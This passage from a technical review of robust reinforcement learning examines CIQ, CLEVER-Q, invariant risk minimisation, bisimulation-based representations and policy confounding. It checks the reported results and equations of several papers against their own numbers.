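where p is the predicted probability of corruption. The published equation has no minus sign. Take a corrupted observation, for which i is 1. A good prediction of p = 0.9 makes the printed term −0.11, and a bad prediction of p = 0.1 makes it −2.30. Training lowers the loss, so it would favour the bad prediction and push p towards zero without limit. This must be a misprint, because an agent trained that way would have a label predictor that is confidently wrong, and could hardly have produced the reported results.

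### Results in four environments

Yang and colleagues tested CIQ on two versions of Cartpole. In one, the agent observes measurements of the cart and pole, and the target score is 195. In the other, it observes a 400 × 600 image. They also tested CIQ on Banana Collector, a 3D game with 37 numbers in its observation and a target score of 12, and on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft and the target score is 200. The interference probability ranged from 0% to 50%. They trained each agent 50 times and stopped each run when the agent reached the target score or had played 400 episodes.

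The comparison included five other agents, and three of them also had the labels during training.

| Agent | Labels in training | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | Learns from interfered observations with no other help |
| DQN-CF | Yes | Takes the label as an extra input; a separate classifier supplies it in testing |
| DQN-SA | Yes | Repeats its last action from a clean observation when a classifier detects interference |
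| DVRLQ | No | Infers the hidden state from past observations |
| DVRLQ-CF | Yes | Does the same, with a classifier for the label |

CIQ did better than all five other agents under every type of interference. Plain DQN could not handle 20% interference. DQN-CF and DQN-SA came close to CIQ in some environments but did poorly in others, and the two DVRLQ agents missed the target in most experiments. Every network had 9.7 million parameters, so network size does not explain CIQ's better results.

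CIQ also tolerated some change in the interference rate between training and testing. Agents trained at 30% interference scored 195 on Cartpole when tested at 10%, 20% or 30%. Agents trained at 10% and tested at 30%, a harder case, scored 182.8, a little short of the target.

### Interference of a type not seen in training

CIQ does much worse when the type of interference changes. Yang and colleagues tested this on Cartpole at 20% interference with CIQ-MI, a version with one encoder and a separate module for each type of interference.

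| Trained on | Tested on Gaussian | Tested on adversarial | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 195.1 | 154.2 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial | 153.9 | 195.0 | 105.1 |
| Both | 195.0 | 195.0 | 195.0 |

An agent trained only on Gaussian noise falls about 41 points short of the target of 195 under adversarial perturbation, and scores less than half the target on the mixture.

The scores on the mixture are surprisingly low. If half of the corrupted frames were of the familiar type, one would expect a score between 154.2 and 195.1, but the scores are far below both. Perhaps each type was applied independently with a probability of 20%, which would corrupt 36% of frames. The two types may also do more harm together, since a stack of four frames can contain both.

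The agent probably transfers poorly because its label predictor learns to recognize only one kind of corruption. Gaussian noise moves each number by a different random amount, while an FGSM step moves every number by the same amount. A predictor trained only on Gaussian noise may therefore label an FGSM frame as clean and send it to the wrong head. In causal terms, the agent learned to invert the equation that produces the observation from the true state, and the new interference changes that equation.

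Training on both types of interference solves the problem for those two types. A designer who can list a sensor's likely faults could train on each of them, but an attacker has no reason to limit interference to those faults.

### CLEVER-Q, a score for local robustness

Yang and colleagues also proposed CLEVER-Q, a measure of how much an observation can change before the agent chooses a different action. They adapted it from CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers.

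Let a* be the agent's preferred action in state s and let a be some other action. The gap between their Q-values is

g(s) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

Suppose that, within some region around s, the gap changes by at most L for each unit of distance. L is the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of g in that region. A perturbation δ can then shrink the gap by at most L · ‖δ‖, so a* remains the preferred action as long as

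‖δ‖ < g(s) / L

If the gap is 0.6 and the constant is 3, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can make the agent prefer a. The score is the smallest such bound across all alternative actions. For example, a third action might have a gap of 1.0 and a constant of 10. The agent values it less than a, but a perturbation of just over 0.1 might be enough to make the agent prefer it, so the score would be 0.1.

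The constant holds only inside the region where it was measured. If that region has a radius of 0.15, the guarantee from the first calculation is capped at 0.15, even though the division gives 0.2. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes this cap in its formula for classifiers, but the CLEVER-Q theorem leaves it out.

On Cartpole with 20% adversarial interference, CIQ had an average CLEVER-Q score of 0.236 and DQN had 0.171. At 30%, the scores were 0.230 for CIQ and 0.052 for DQN. CLEVER-Q covers small perturbations of clean observations. A black-out or a burst of strong noise changes the observation much more, so the score has little relevance to most of the interference CIQ was built for.

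A high score also doesn't mean that the agent acts well. For example, if an agent's Q-values are the same for every observation and favour pushing left, L is zero and its score is infinite, but it always pushes the cart left and the pole falls over almost at once.

### Why an estimated constant gives no guarantee

The division gives a guarantee only if L is the true constant or an upper bound on it. Finding the exact value is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that even good approximation is hard in general. CLEVER therefore estimates L. It measures the slope at many random points near s, records the largest value in each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima. Its estimate is the upper end of the fitted distribution.

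Random points can miss the steepest place, which makes the estimated constant too low. If the true constant in the example above is 6 instead of 3, the safe radius is 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.15 may change the action even though the score implies safety up to 0.2.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where the estimate fails completely. The construction rounds a fragile network's inputs to one of 255 levels. The network remains about as fragile as before, but its output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The sampled slopes are all zero, so CLEVER scores the network as perfectly robust. Goodfellow adds that numerical rounding errors can have the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

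Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for engineers who know how their network works. These engineers can skip the rounding step when they compute slopes, since rounding barely changes the input. On an image classifier, this removed the false gain in robustness. The average score for the easiest wrong label was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with rounding and this fix. But the engineer must know where the jumps are, and the score is still an estimate.

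Goodfellow's objection is especially relevant to CIQ because its Q-values switch from one head to the other when the predicted label changes from clean to corrupted. Slopes on either side of the switch don't measure how far the Q-values jump. Skipping over the jump doesn't help here either, because the two heads are different networks and their outputs need not be close. The smallest perturbation that changes CIQ's action may well be one that flips the label, and CLEVER-Q could miss it.

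How often the estimate is wrong depends on the network. The original CLEVER paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), compared the scores for two image classifiers with actual attacks. The score was below the size of the successful perturbation in more than 96% of cases, and in the rest an attack succeeded inside the supposedly safe radius. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) checked CLEVER against a method that computes proven bounds. CLEVER's constants were about 1% too low on average, which slightly overstates robustness. For one network, CLEVER returned 127 at one point in training and values below 4 at all others, and the proven bounds showed that the 127 was wrong.

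Newer methods compute a proven upper bound on L, which gives a guaranteed radius. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtained certified radii about six times as large on average as those from a cruder bound. The CLEVER-Q formula could use such a bound, although the switch between CIQ's heads would need separate treatment.

### An action agreement of 1.22%

The other robustness measure, the action correction rate, is the share of steps in an episode on which the agent takes the same action on the interfered observation as it would have taken on the clean one. Under adversarial interference at 30%, the rate was 98.10% for CIQ and 1.22% for DQN.

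DQN's figure cannot be a share of all steps. When the whole input is clean, the two observations are identical, so the agent must choose the same action for both. With four stacked frames and a 30% chance of interference in each, all four are clean on 0.7⁴ of steps, or about 24%. A rate over all steps should therefore be at least about 24%.

| Interference | Steps with four clean frames | DQN's rate, Gaussian | DQN's rate, adversarial |
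|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 82.10% | 62.23% |
| 20% | 41% | 72.15% | 9.68% |
| 30% | 24% | 69.74% | 1.22% |

The Gaussian figures are all above the minimum, but the adversarial figures are all below it. If DQN had used only the newest frame, the minimum at 30% interference would be 70%, and the conflict would be worse.

Random exploration doesn't explain the figure, because Cartpole has two actions and two random choices would match about half the time. A rate near 1% requires an attack that reverses the action almost every time. That is plausible if the experimenters counted only the attacked steps, or if they attacked every frame they measured. In either case, the rate doesn't follow the published definition and overstates how often 30% interference would change DQN's action.

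CIQ's advantage on this measure may still be real, since its rate is close to 100% however the measure is interpreted. But the agent that always pushes left would have a rate of exactly 100%, so the returns are better evidence for CIQ than either of the robustness measures.

### Causal reasoning or supervised fault detection

The main experiments give CIQ very little causal reasoning to do, although its name suggests that it succeeds by reasoning about causes. In the clinic where physicians chose treatments by age, the records were misleading because age also affected recovery. CIQ's training instead corrupts observations at random, much as a randomised trial assigns treatments. Nothing influences both the corruption and the reward, so there is no confounding to remove. The variable zₜ appears as a common cause in the graph because it is defined to include the interference label.

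Real interference could easily be confounded. Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera mostly during the evening rush hour. Blinded frames would then coincide with heavy traffic, and the head for corrupted observations would learn to slow down whenever it was in use. It would then slow down needlessly on an empty road at sunset. CIQ has no mechanism to prevent this, because its two heads learn correlations like any other network, each from its own share of the data.

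A simpler account is that CIQ is a fault detector attached to two specialised policies, and that it works because its training labels identify the faulty observations. DQN-CF is the best available test of this, because it has the same labels and a classifier to predict them. CIQ did better, so access to labels can't be the whole explanation. However, the two agents also differ in several ordinary engineering choices. CIQ trains its encoder on the labels and the Q-values together, keeps a history of predicted labels, and has a separate head for corrupted observations. DQN-CF trains with perfect labels as input, then has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes it didn't encounter in training.

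Yang and colleagues also removed one component of CIQ at a time and concluded from these ablations that the architecture matters. The ablations don't settle the question either, because a fault detector with two heads would also get worse without its labels or its switch. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by making the interference depend on the state during training and then breaking that link in testing, as in the sunset example.

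The paper also tries to support its causal graph by estimating the average treatment effect, meaning the average change in Q-values that interference causes. It then reports three checks on the estimate: adding a random common cause, replacing the treatment with a placebo, and dropping a random part of the data. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but passing them doesn't show that the graph is right. The estimate also concerns the network's own Q-values, which may be wrong, rather than the reward the agent receives. The text defines the effect for a single state as a difference between two outcomes, but the published formula is a weighted average of them.

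Information about faults can help in training even without a causal model. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) studied robots with failing thrusters. During training, the critic, the network that estimates how well the policy is doing, received the true condition of each thruster. The policy never received this information but still learned to cope with the failures. This suggests that much of CIQ's benefit could come from the labels themselves, though it doesn't test CIQ directly, because thruster faults change the effects of the robot's actions rather than its observations.

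### The missing adaptive attack

None of the four types of interference is an adaptive attack. The adversarial type uses a single gradient step on the DQN loss and is applied at random times. CIQ also trains on the same type of attack that it is later tested on.

An attacker who knew about the label predictor would search for a perturbation that changes the action while the predicted label remains "clean". The agent would then use the head that was not trained to discount the newest observation. An attacker could also make clean frames look corrupted, so that the agent acts on old information unnecessarily. Both attacks would be stronger if the attacker chose when to use them. Until someone tests these attacks, CIQ's results are evidence that it resists faults and simple perturbations of a familiar type, but they provide little evidence about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

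### Related and later methods

*Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2022) applies the same idea to recognising objects in noisy pictures. The hidden variable is the concept in the picture, such as "cat", and a binary treatment label marks whether the image contains added noise or some other extra pattern. As in CIQ, the network receives this label in training and infers it in testing. The classifier performed competitively on noisy images. An image classifier doesn't act on its surroundings, so the result doesn't show how errors build up over an episode.

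Other researchers have dealt with bad observations without using causal terms. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) also first detects suspect observations, but then repairs them instead of switching to another set of Q-values. The policy can stay unchanged, while CIQ has to learn its policy and detector together.

Memory is another option when a sensor cuts out for a while. *MEMBOT* (2025) gives a robot a separate module that maintains an estimate of the hidden state, and the policy acts on that estimate. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which LSTM policies did better under sensor failures than both memoryless networks and classical filters. CIQ's memory on Cartpole is four frames long, so a five-step black-out leaves it with no clean observation.

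## Invariant features learned across several training environments

CIQ needs labels showing which training observations are corrupted. Those labels don't help when a correlation shifts, because every observation is then accurate. Other methods instead use labels showing which environment each observation came from. Suppose brightness and heavy traffic go together in 95% of steps in one city but only 60% in another, while traffic affects the reward the same way in both. A learner that compares the two cities can identify brightness as the unreliable cue.

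### Invariant causal prediction

The search by Peters and colleagues keeps only the variables that appear in every stable set of predictors. With the car's speed held fixed, there are four sets to test across the two cities.

| Predictors | Same relation to reward in both cities? |
|---|---|
| None | Only if heavy traffic is equally common in both |
| Brightness | No |
| Traffic | Yes |
| Brightness and traffic | Yes |

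If the second city has more traffic, two sets pass, and the only variable they share is traffic. If heavy traffic is equally common in both cities, the empty set passes too. The passing sets then share no variable, so the search returns nothing, even though traffic is a cause.

This caution guarantees a limit on false positives. At a 95% confidence level, for example, the method has at most a 5% chance of naming any variable that isn't a true cause. The user doesn't have to know which variables changed between environments. But the main results cover linear relations without hidden confounders.

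The search is also slow because it tests every subset of the variables. Twelve variables have 4,096 subsets, and the pixels of an 84 × 84 image have 2⁷⁰⁵⁶. Single pixels are poor candidates for causes anyway, since a car covers different pixels as it moves.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network instead of searching through subsets. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues look for a representation Φ, a function from raw input to features, such that the same predictor on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment.

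They illustrate the idea with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best predictor that uses both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best predictor that uses X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both, so only that predictor is invariant.

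In the training environment where σ² is 10, the invariant predictor has a mean squared error of 10, compared with 0.91 for the predictor that uses both inputs. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, the predictor that uses both inputs is wrong by more than 900,000, while the invariant predictor is unaffected.

Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ here, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and their variance doubles from one environment to the other. IRM requires only that the average of Y given the features stay the same.

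Exact IRM places one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The gradient shows whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty grows. The weight λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy.

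*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested IRMv1 on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to predict a label, which matched the digit's group (0–4 or 5–9) in 75% of cases. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
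| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No predictor that ignores colour can average more than 75% accuracy, so IRMv1 achieved most of the possible accuracy. The network trained on grey images did better, but only because the experimenters already knew that colour was the problem.

### Block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended invariant prediction to agents, whose actions, unlike a classifier's predictions, affect what they encounter next. In the paper's setting, all environments share hidden states, a transition rule and rewards, but each environment turns states into observations in its own way. For example, several cameras might film the same robot from different angles.

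They make three main assumptions:

- Each observation can come from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state.
- Variables influence each other only from one step to the next, never within a step.
- Each environment results from an intervention on one observed variable. For all environments to share the same hidden dynamics, that variable must not affect the reward, even indirectly.

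The block assumption excludes many sensor faults and attacks. If a camera goes black, the same black frame could come from any state. Suppose the frame is equally likely to come from a state with value 10 or a state with value 2. Any single estimate of the state's value will then be wrong by at least 4 on average, however well the agent has learned. The method suits changes in scenery that leave the state visible.

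### Why the policy needs the ancestors of the reward

The reward's ancestors are the variables that affect it directly, called its parents, along with the parents' own parents, and so on. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues proved that these ancestors form a sufficient state abstraction, meaning an agent can discard every other variable without losing anything it needs to predict rewards.

The proof has to show that two observations with the same ancestor values are interchangeable. They give the same expected reward because the reward depends only on its parents, which are in the ancestor set. They also give the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values because everything that influences an ancestor is itself an ancestor. Both facts hold in every environment because the environments differ only in variables outside the set.

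CartPole shows why the reward's causal parents alone are not enough to predict the return. The reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, since the agent earns a point for every step on which both stay within limits. When the cart is in the centre and the pole is upright, the reward is the same whether the pole is still or swinging quickly to the right. But the swinging pole may fall within a few steps, so the expected return differs. The agent therefore also needs the velocities of the cart and the pole, which are parents of the next position and angle.

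### Bisimulation and the error in the Q-values

Bisimulation defines precisely when two states are equivalent for an agent. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. For a robot that washes dishes, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar. Grouping observations by the ancestors of the reward produces groups of bisimilar states.

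A learned representation will only be approximately right. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues bound the resulting error in the Q-values by

(J_R + γ · L · J_D) / (1 − γ)

J_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. J_D is the largest distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state, measured in the representation. L is the most that the policy's value can change per unit of that distance.

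If J_R is 0.01, J_D is 0.02, L is 1 and γ is 0.99, the error added at each step is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.0298. Dividing this by 1 − γ = 0.01 sums the discounted errors over all future steps and gives a bound of 2.98.

If the agent can earn at most 1 per step, the largest possible Q-value is 100, so the error is about 3% of the maximum. But one action is often only slightly better than another, and the agent could rank two actions wrongly if their Q-values differ by less than 5.96, twice the bound. The bound also depends heavily on L, rising to 20.8 when L is 10.

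J_R and J_D are maxima over all observations, including those in environments the agent has never encountered. The errors can be low on the training backgrounds and still be high on a new one, so the bound can't certify a policy from training data alone.

### Searching for the ancestors

If the variables are known and their relations are linear, the agent can find the reward's ancestors by running invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It starts with the reward as the target, then targets each cause it finds, until no new variables appear. On CartPole, the search would go from the reward to position and angle, then to the velocities.

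Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested this on a system with three variables, where x₁ and x₂ each depend on their own previous value and x₃ is a noisy copy of the previous x₂. The method selected x₁ and x₂ using data from three training environments. A linear model using only these two variables had zero generalisation error when the experimenters set x₃ to new values. A model using all three did badly, because even a small weight on x₃ can cause a large error. For example, with a weight of 0.01, setting x₃ to 10,000 shifts the prediction by 100.

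The theorem requires environments that differ only outside the ancestor set, but the search would return nothing in such environments. A policy that ignores the variables outside that set would receive the same distribution of rewards in every environment, so the empty set would pass the invariance test. The experiment avoided this by changing the noise in all three variables, including the two that mattered. According to the paper's appendix, such changes break the shared dynamics. The search can therefore find the right variables in a case that the theorem doesn't cover.

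### Learning the features from images

For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues train a network called MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction). One encoder, shared by all environments, should capture the state, while a separate encoder for each environment should capture the rest of the image. A decoder predicts the next image from both sets of features, but the reward model uses only the shared ones. A classifier is also trained to identify the environment from the shared features, while the shared encoder is trained to prevent it from doing so.

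That last step can remove too much. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a true cause may be more common in one environment than in another. If two cities had different amounts of traffic, traffic would help the classifier identify the city, so training would push the encoder to remove information about it.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues ran three nonlinear experiments, each with two training environments and ten random seeds. They published the results as curves, without a table of scores.

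| Task | What differed between environments | Result in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the motion of a simulated running robot | Background colour | MISA had a lower error than training on pooled data, and IRM was hard to tune |
| Imitating an expert that controls the same robot | Camera angle | MISA's error grew, but more slowly than the alternatives' |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | An extra input equal to one measurement times 1 or 2 in training and 3 in testing | MISA's return dropped much less than that of ordinary training or IRM |

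In the pole task, the experimenters also added noise to the real measurement but not to the scaled copy. This encouraged the agent to rely on the copy, much as an unreliable traffic detector encouraged the car to rely on brightness. In the test, an agent that had learned to divide the copy by 1.5, the average training factor, would read every value as twice its true size.

MISA could not separate the robot from its background with only one training environment. The spurious features were simple in all three tasks, so the results don't show that two environments would be enough for real street scenes.

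### Deep bisimulation for control

Deep bisimulation for control (DBC) learns from images without environment labels. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that the distance between two encoded observations matches how differently they behave:

distance = |difference in reward| + γ · (distance between predicted next states)

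If two observations have rewards of 1.0 and 0.7, their predicted next states are 2 apart, and γ is 0.9, the encoder should place the observations 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 apart. If two images differ only in their clouds, both terms should be zero and the encoder should give them the same code. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image would have to preserve the clouds.

A reconstruction-based method generally did best on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when natural videos played in the background. An encoder trained with moving circles in the background also worked with natural video.

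In a simulated motorway task, a car using DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the images. The DBC car covered 100 metres in 24% of episodes, compared with 12% for SAC. The driving was still poor, and the learning curves come from only three seeds.

In theory, an exact bisimulation representation keeps the ancestors of the reward and nothing else. Training data may not contain enough information to find it. If heavy traffic always came with daylight, an encoder that recorded brightness would produce the same distances as one that recorded traffic, and DBC would have no reason to prefer traffic. (Ding and colleagues later tested DBC under shifted correlations.)

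*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes another difficulty, which arises when rewards are mostly zero or constant. On CartPole, for example, nearly every step earns 1. If every reward in a batch is the same, the encoder can satisfy the distance rule perfectly by assigning all observations the same code, which gives the policy no information.

### Too few environments, or the wrong ones

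Training can reveal that a variable is spurious only if the variable differs across the training environments. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give the example of a variable that has the same value in every training environment. A representation that includes it passes every test in training but fails when the variable changes.

Even when the training environments vary the spurious features, there may be too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that changes with the environment. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM reliably finds the invariant predictor only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. For example, if the background is spurious and takes 100 numbers to describe, IRM needs at least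 101 environments.

With fewer environments, some combination of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in all of them by coincidence. IRM can't distinguish this relation from a causal one, and its objective favours a predictor that uses the combination because the extra information lowers the training error. The coloured-digit test had only one spurious feature, colour, which may be why two environments were enough.

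For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that has a near-zero IRM penalty but uses only the invariant features near the training environments and the spurious ones everywhere else. With 100 spurious dimensions, one version of it behaves like the ideal predictor on all but about four training examples in a million. In a sufficiently distant environment it behaves like an ordinary predictor, and if the spurious correlation reverses there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not how often training would find it.

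The practical version of IRM can also fail on a very small problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two binary inputs. One matched the label in 90% of cases in every environment. The other matched it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments but in only 10% in the test environment. The test loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. More training environments of the same kind would not have fixed this. However, all three predictors chose the same labels, so in this example they were equally accurate, and the practical version's higher loss came only from how confident it was in each prediction.

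### Replies to the negative results

Kamath and colleagues point out that the nonlinear construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise the region each one occupies. Environments with more overlap might prevent this, but that doesn't help in experiments where each environment has its own fixed background colour, since no image from one could have come from another.

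Other researchers replaced IRM with algorithms that need fewer environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the same linear model as Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its algorithms look for the directions in which the data's statistics change between environments and discard them, instead of training a predictor with a penalty. An algorithm that compares only averages still needs 101 environments for 100 spurious dimensions. One that also compares how the features vary together needs the same small number of environments however many spurious dimensions there are.

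A later version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the averages of several classes at once, so with ten classes it needs 11 environments to handle 100 spurious dimensions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives a method for which the required number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions, under additional assumptions about how the environments differ. It also proves that, even under those assumptions, IRM needs a number of environments proportional to the number of spurious dimensions.

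These replies show that IRM needs this many environments but not every method does. Their guarantees cover classifiers and linear mixtures, though, not an agent that learns from camera images and chooses what it sees next.

### Removing the spurious features by hand

CausalPPO avoids these difficulties because its designer decides which features are causal. In the CartPole experiment by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, it was the policy that received only the physical measurements, and it closed 99.8% to 100% of the gap between ordinary PPO's training and test scores.

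This figure measures how well the mask works and involves no causal discovery. It also does not measure how good the policy is. An agent that pushed the cart at random would score about the same in training and testing, so it would also close nearly the whole gap.

A designer can't apply such a mask to an image, because the same pixels may show a car in one frame and the sky in the next. Another option is to change the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour, and the robot's policy learned this correlation.

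The Cupid method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival method, which trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book. Rebalancing weakens the correlation in the training data, so the policy can keep learning from the whole image. But it can only work if some demonstrations break the correlation. If every horizontal pull had a white background and every vertical pull had another colour, reweighting the data could not separate pull direction from background colour.

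## Policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour creates spurious correlations

In the examples so far, the spurious correlation, such as between brightness and traffic or between a background colour and a movement, was in the data before the agent began to learn. An agent can also create such a correlation itself. As it settles on a policy, it visits fewer states in the same order, so features that once varied independently start to occur together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

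### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent observes its location at every step, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and a small penalty for each step favours short routes. The agent's network receives a stack of recent observations, so the signal is still available when the agent has to choose a goal.

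Early in training the agent wanders, and its location is only weakly correlated with the signal. Later it settles on one route for each colour, for example along the top of the maze after green and along the bottom after purple. An agent in the top lane must then have received the green signal. After the first move, the agent can ignore the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

The habit fails when something pushes the agent off its route. In the test version of the maze, a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip from the top lane to the bottom one, or the reverse. If the signal was green, the agent takes the top lane, slips to the bottom one, and continues to the purple goal, as it always has from that lane. An agent that still used the signal would head for the green goal from either lane.

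### What the agent can afford to ignore

A state representation is the part of the available information that the agent's decisions depend on. It is Markov if it predicts the reward and the next represented state after any action, in every state of the environment (the bisimulation requirement). In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location.

A policy-relative Markov representation, which Suau and colleagues call π-Markov, must predict correctly only for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. This can require much less information. An agent that never moves needs none, because every step is the same. For the agent with one route per colour, location is enough from the first move onwards.

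Suau and colleagues proved that whenever a policy-relative representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, policy confounding is the reason. The best policies are especially prone to policy confounding because they tend to follow a few efficient routes, where much of the information is redundant.

The agent may also come to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If it always walks the same route from the same starting point, the number of steps taken so far determines its location. A policy could then choose every move from the step count alone and ignore the agent's location. After a single delay, the agent would make all its later moves in the wrong places.

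### How a policy opens a back-door path

The colour of the signal determines which goal pays, so it affects the reward. If the agent moves at random, the signal has no influence on where it goes. Once the policy responds to the signal, the graph gains an arrow from the signal to the first move:

signal → first move → later location → reward  
signal → reward

Location now affects reward causally, because the agent must stand on a goal to collect anything. Location is also connected to reward by a back-door path, which runs from location back through the first move to the signal, and then to reward. An agent that remembers the signal can close this path by holding the signal constant.

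Suau and colleagues represent the policy as the confounder, a common cause of present and future observations. In the maze, the common cause is more precisely the signal, because it varies between episodes while a settled policy does not. The policy connects the signal to the agent's location.

Formally, a policy confounds a representation if observing the representation and setting it give different rewards or different next states. For example, under the best policy, an agent observed at the green goal always receives a reward of 1. If someone places the agent there, written do(location = green goal), the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

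This complicates Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent learning from its own actions mostly avoids confounding. The agent in the maze takes every action itself and has access to everything it needs, but it still comes to rely on a non-causal correlation because its network drops the variable that would have blocked the back-door path.

### Training and evaluation returns

Suau and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, with ten random seeds for each result. Every evaluation forced the agent off its usual route.

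| Environment | Shortcut available in training | Change in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Location stands in for the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other lane |
| Key2Door | Being near the door implies having the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | The agent always stays in the top row, so it can ignore which row it is in | A diversion sends it to the bottom row |

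Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent's observation includes its row at every step, but the network learns to ignore the row.

The returns were published as curves, without a table. With PPO, the training and evaluation returns rose together at first in all three environments. The evaluation return then fell as the agent committed to a route, but the training return stayed high and so did not reveal the problem. DQN performed optimally in both the training and evaluation environments, apart from a small gap that Suau (2024), in *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, attributes to longer routes in the evaluation environments.

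The stated penalty of 0.1 per step does not seem to fit the published graph for the maze. A correct route takes eight moves, which would limit the return to about 0.2, but the graph's scale runs up to 1.0. A penalty of 0.01, the value in a later paper on the same maze, fits better. An eight-move route would then return about 0.92 at the right goal and about −1.08 at the wrong one.

To check whether the PPO agent had stopped using the signal, the experimenters gave the network the same stack of observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice near the end of the top lane, as it should. By 100,000 steps, further training had removed that effect, and the signal mattered only at the start.

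### Out-of-trajectory generalisation

Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation. They describe an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room to fetch coffee and comes back with copies. It had practised both errands, and the longer route to the coffee machine had always been open. A failure on a wet floor would be of a different kind, because the robot had never driven on one.

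Ice and blocked corridors change the environment too, but this case differs from an ordinary shift between training and use because the training environment contained everything the agent needed to learn the right behaviour. The ice alters the transition rule, but its effect is the same as two ordinary moves up or down, which the agent could have made in the original maze. By contrast, a car that has encountered heavy traffic only in daylight could not have learned the right behaviour from its training environment.

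The grid-world experiments do not show how common the problem is elsewhere. Suau and colleagues point to earlier findings that are consistent with policy confounding, though the original experiments were not designed to test for it. In Atari games without randomness, a policy can score highly by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. Other agents chose their actions based on a game timer or clouds in the background, which happened to track their progress through a level. Well-trained simulated robots also failed when they started from postures that their own policy never produced.

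### Why more data from the same policy does not help

If the agent always takes the top lane after a green signal, a million more episodes will contain no example of a green signal in the bottom lane, and lane and signal will remain perfectly correlated. Learning from several environments has the same weakness if the agent follows the same routes in all of them, so the data has to include different behaviour.

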